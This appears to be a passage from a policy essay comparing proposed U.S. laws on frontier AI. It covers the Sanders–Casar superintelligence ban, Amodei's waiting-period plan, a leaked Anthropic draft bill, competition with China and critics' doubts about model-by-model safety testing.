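The bill's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence, which its sponsors have described in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains.

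The first version could plausibly cover models already on sale. GPT-6 Astra matches or beats skilled people at mathematics, programming and hacking, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. The department might then have to destroy products that millions of people use. The second version is narrower and closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. Testing for that ability directly would be unacceptably dangerous, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. They might reasonably err on the side of caution, but a company facing dissolution would want to know the threshold in advance.

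Casar adds that the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. Amodei would slow such development with a waiting period and oppose it only if it were fully automated.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument doesn't require disaster to be likely, because even a modest chance of a permanent one can outweigh large benefits that would still be available later.

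One reply is that benefits that arrive later will arrive too late for some people, as they did for Amodei's father. A permanent ban would also prevent anyone from building superintelligence after the safety problems have been solved, unless Congress repealed it. A pause with a stated end is easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the argument for it requires only the premise that nobody can control such a system yet.

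### Rivals and China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, some of whom have already published their models' weights. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

A laboratory that loses 90 days in every 210 falls behind its former pace by about 156 days a year. A Chinese rival that kept to that former pace would close a six-month lead in about 14 months and a one-year lead in about 28. With a 14-day wait, the loss is 38 days a year. These are worst cases, because they assume that only the newest model can do the work. They also assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, although some developers train their models on the output of better ones, a practice called distillation.

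Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. He would also block remote access to data centres from China, better protect model weights and crack down on distillation. If chip controls delay Chinese developers as much as the law delays American ones, the United States keeps its lead. That is possible, but the safety of the domestic law would then depend on trade controls that have been evaded before. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, faced questions from Congress that same week over fears that its most advanced chips had reached Beijing.

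An international agreement would deal with the problem more directly, and supporters of a ban and supporters of a slower pace both want one. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of leading American companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In June, Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It acknowledged that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, Scientific American reported.

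Training runs are harder to count than missiles and easier to copy, but an agreement could at least start by limiting the biggest ones, which need large data centres that inspectors can find.

The objection about China is strongest against a ban or a long pause by one country, and weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which would use up only a small part of even a six-month lead.

### Who gains from the rules?

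Established companies often benefit from rules they help write. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's regulation would rely on evaluators whom Anthropic, its investors and its allies control. That overstates the case, since government agencies would do the testing or license the testers. But the field is small, many of its members know one another, and donors to AI safety groups often have links to AI companies. A licensing law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and turn down work where they have a conflict of interest.

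The critics disagree about what Anthropic would gain. Some accuse it of trying to preserve a lead, and others of being behind and wanting its competitors to wait, which can't both be true. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier would restrict the leading company most, so it would be a strange way to protect a lead. Capability thresholds are more open to that charge, because a company that reached a threshold first and had the staff to meet its conditions could operate models above it while others were still completing the paperwork.

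Amodei has a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to examine his proposals carefully but does not weaken the arguments for them. The best evidence of his company's intentions is how it responds to proposed laws, which is why a leaked bill caused so much trouble.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft, and the table compares it with Amodei's essay, published six weeks later.

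| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, training or internal use |
| When | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from listed causes | An unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators, under a defined procedure |
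| Who tests | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| State laws | Overrides some on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to prove its case while the danger was imminent. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly not have met the test for blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

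Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This addressed one complaint but left the restrictions on blocking a model in place. Those restrictions can be defended, because a court hearing protects companies from unexplained shutdowns like the one Anthropic had suffered. But a court could review an order after the government issued it, as California's advisers have proposed, so that a dangerous model would not keep running in the meantime.

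Bullock praised Amodei's November essay but did not believe that it reflected what Anthropic would lobby for. In comments reproduced by Common Dreams, he notes that the company has so far backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. He suggests that someone write the law the essay describes, and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that law. This test seems fair, since Amodei has promised to make advocating for such a law one of his top priorities.

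### Are the plans too weak?

Several safety researchers think even the essay's version would fail. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above partly supports him, because if older models can do most of the work, a 90-day wait slows a fast laboratory much less than it appears to.

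Mowshowitz supports most of the five elements but doubts that the first three would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk assessment that met the law but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another for itself. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that evaluators get less access than employees because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

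Alek Westover and Sheffield, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, make the more basic objection that judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They argue that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

If they are right, the objection affects every plan that lets a developer proceed after passing a test, including OpenAI's. It also makes a ban harder to apply, since officials would have to recognise superintelligence with the same unreliable tests. If the tests are inconclusive, development stays stopped under a ban combined with a pause, but under Amodei's plan regulators would have to find an unacceptable risk to stop it, unless the law put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's second principle does this, at least in words, by requiring the developer to demonstrate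 that its safeguards are sufficient. A law that combined that burden with Amodei's regulators would be stricter than either company's plan, without requiring a permanent ban.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Casar replied that laws are better than blog posts and renewed his call for a ban. The bill was unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to Business Standard. Trump still opposes broad restrictions, so for the rest of his term any binding federal limit would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
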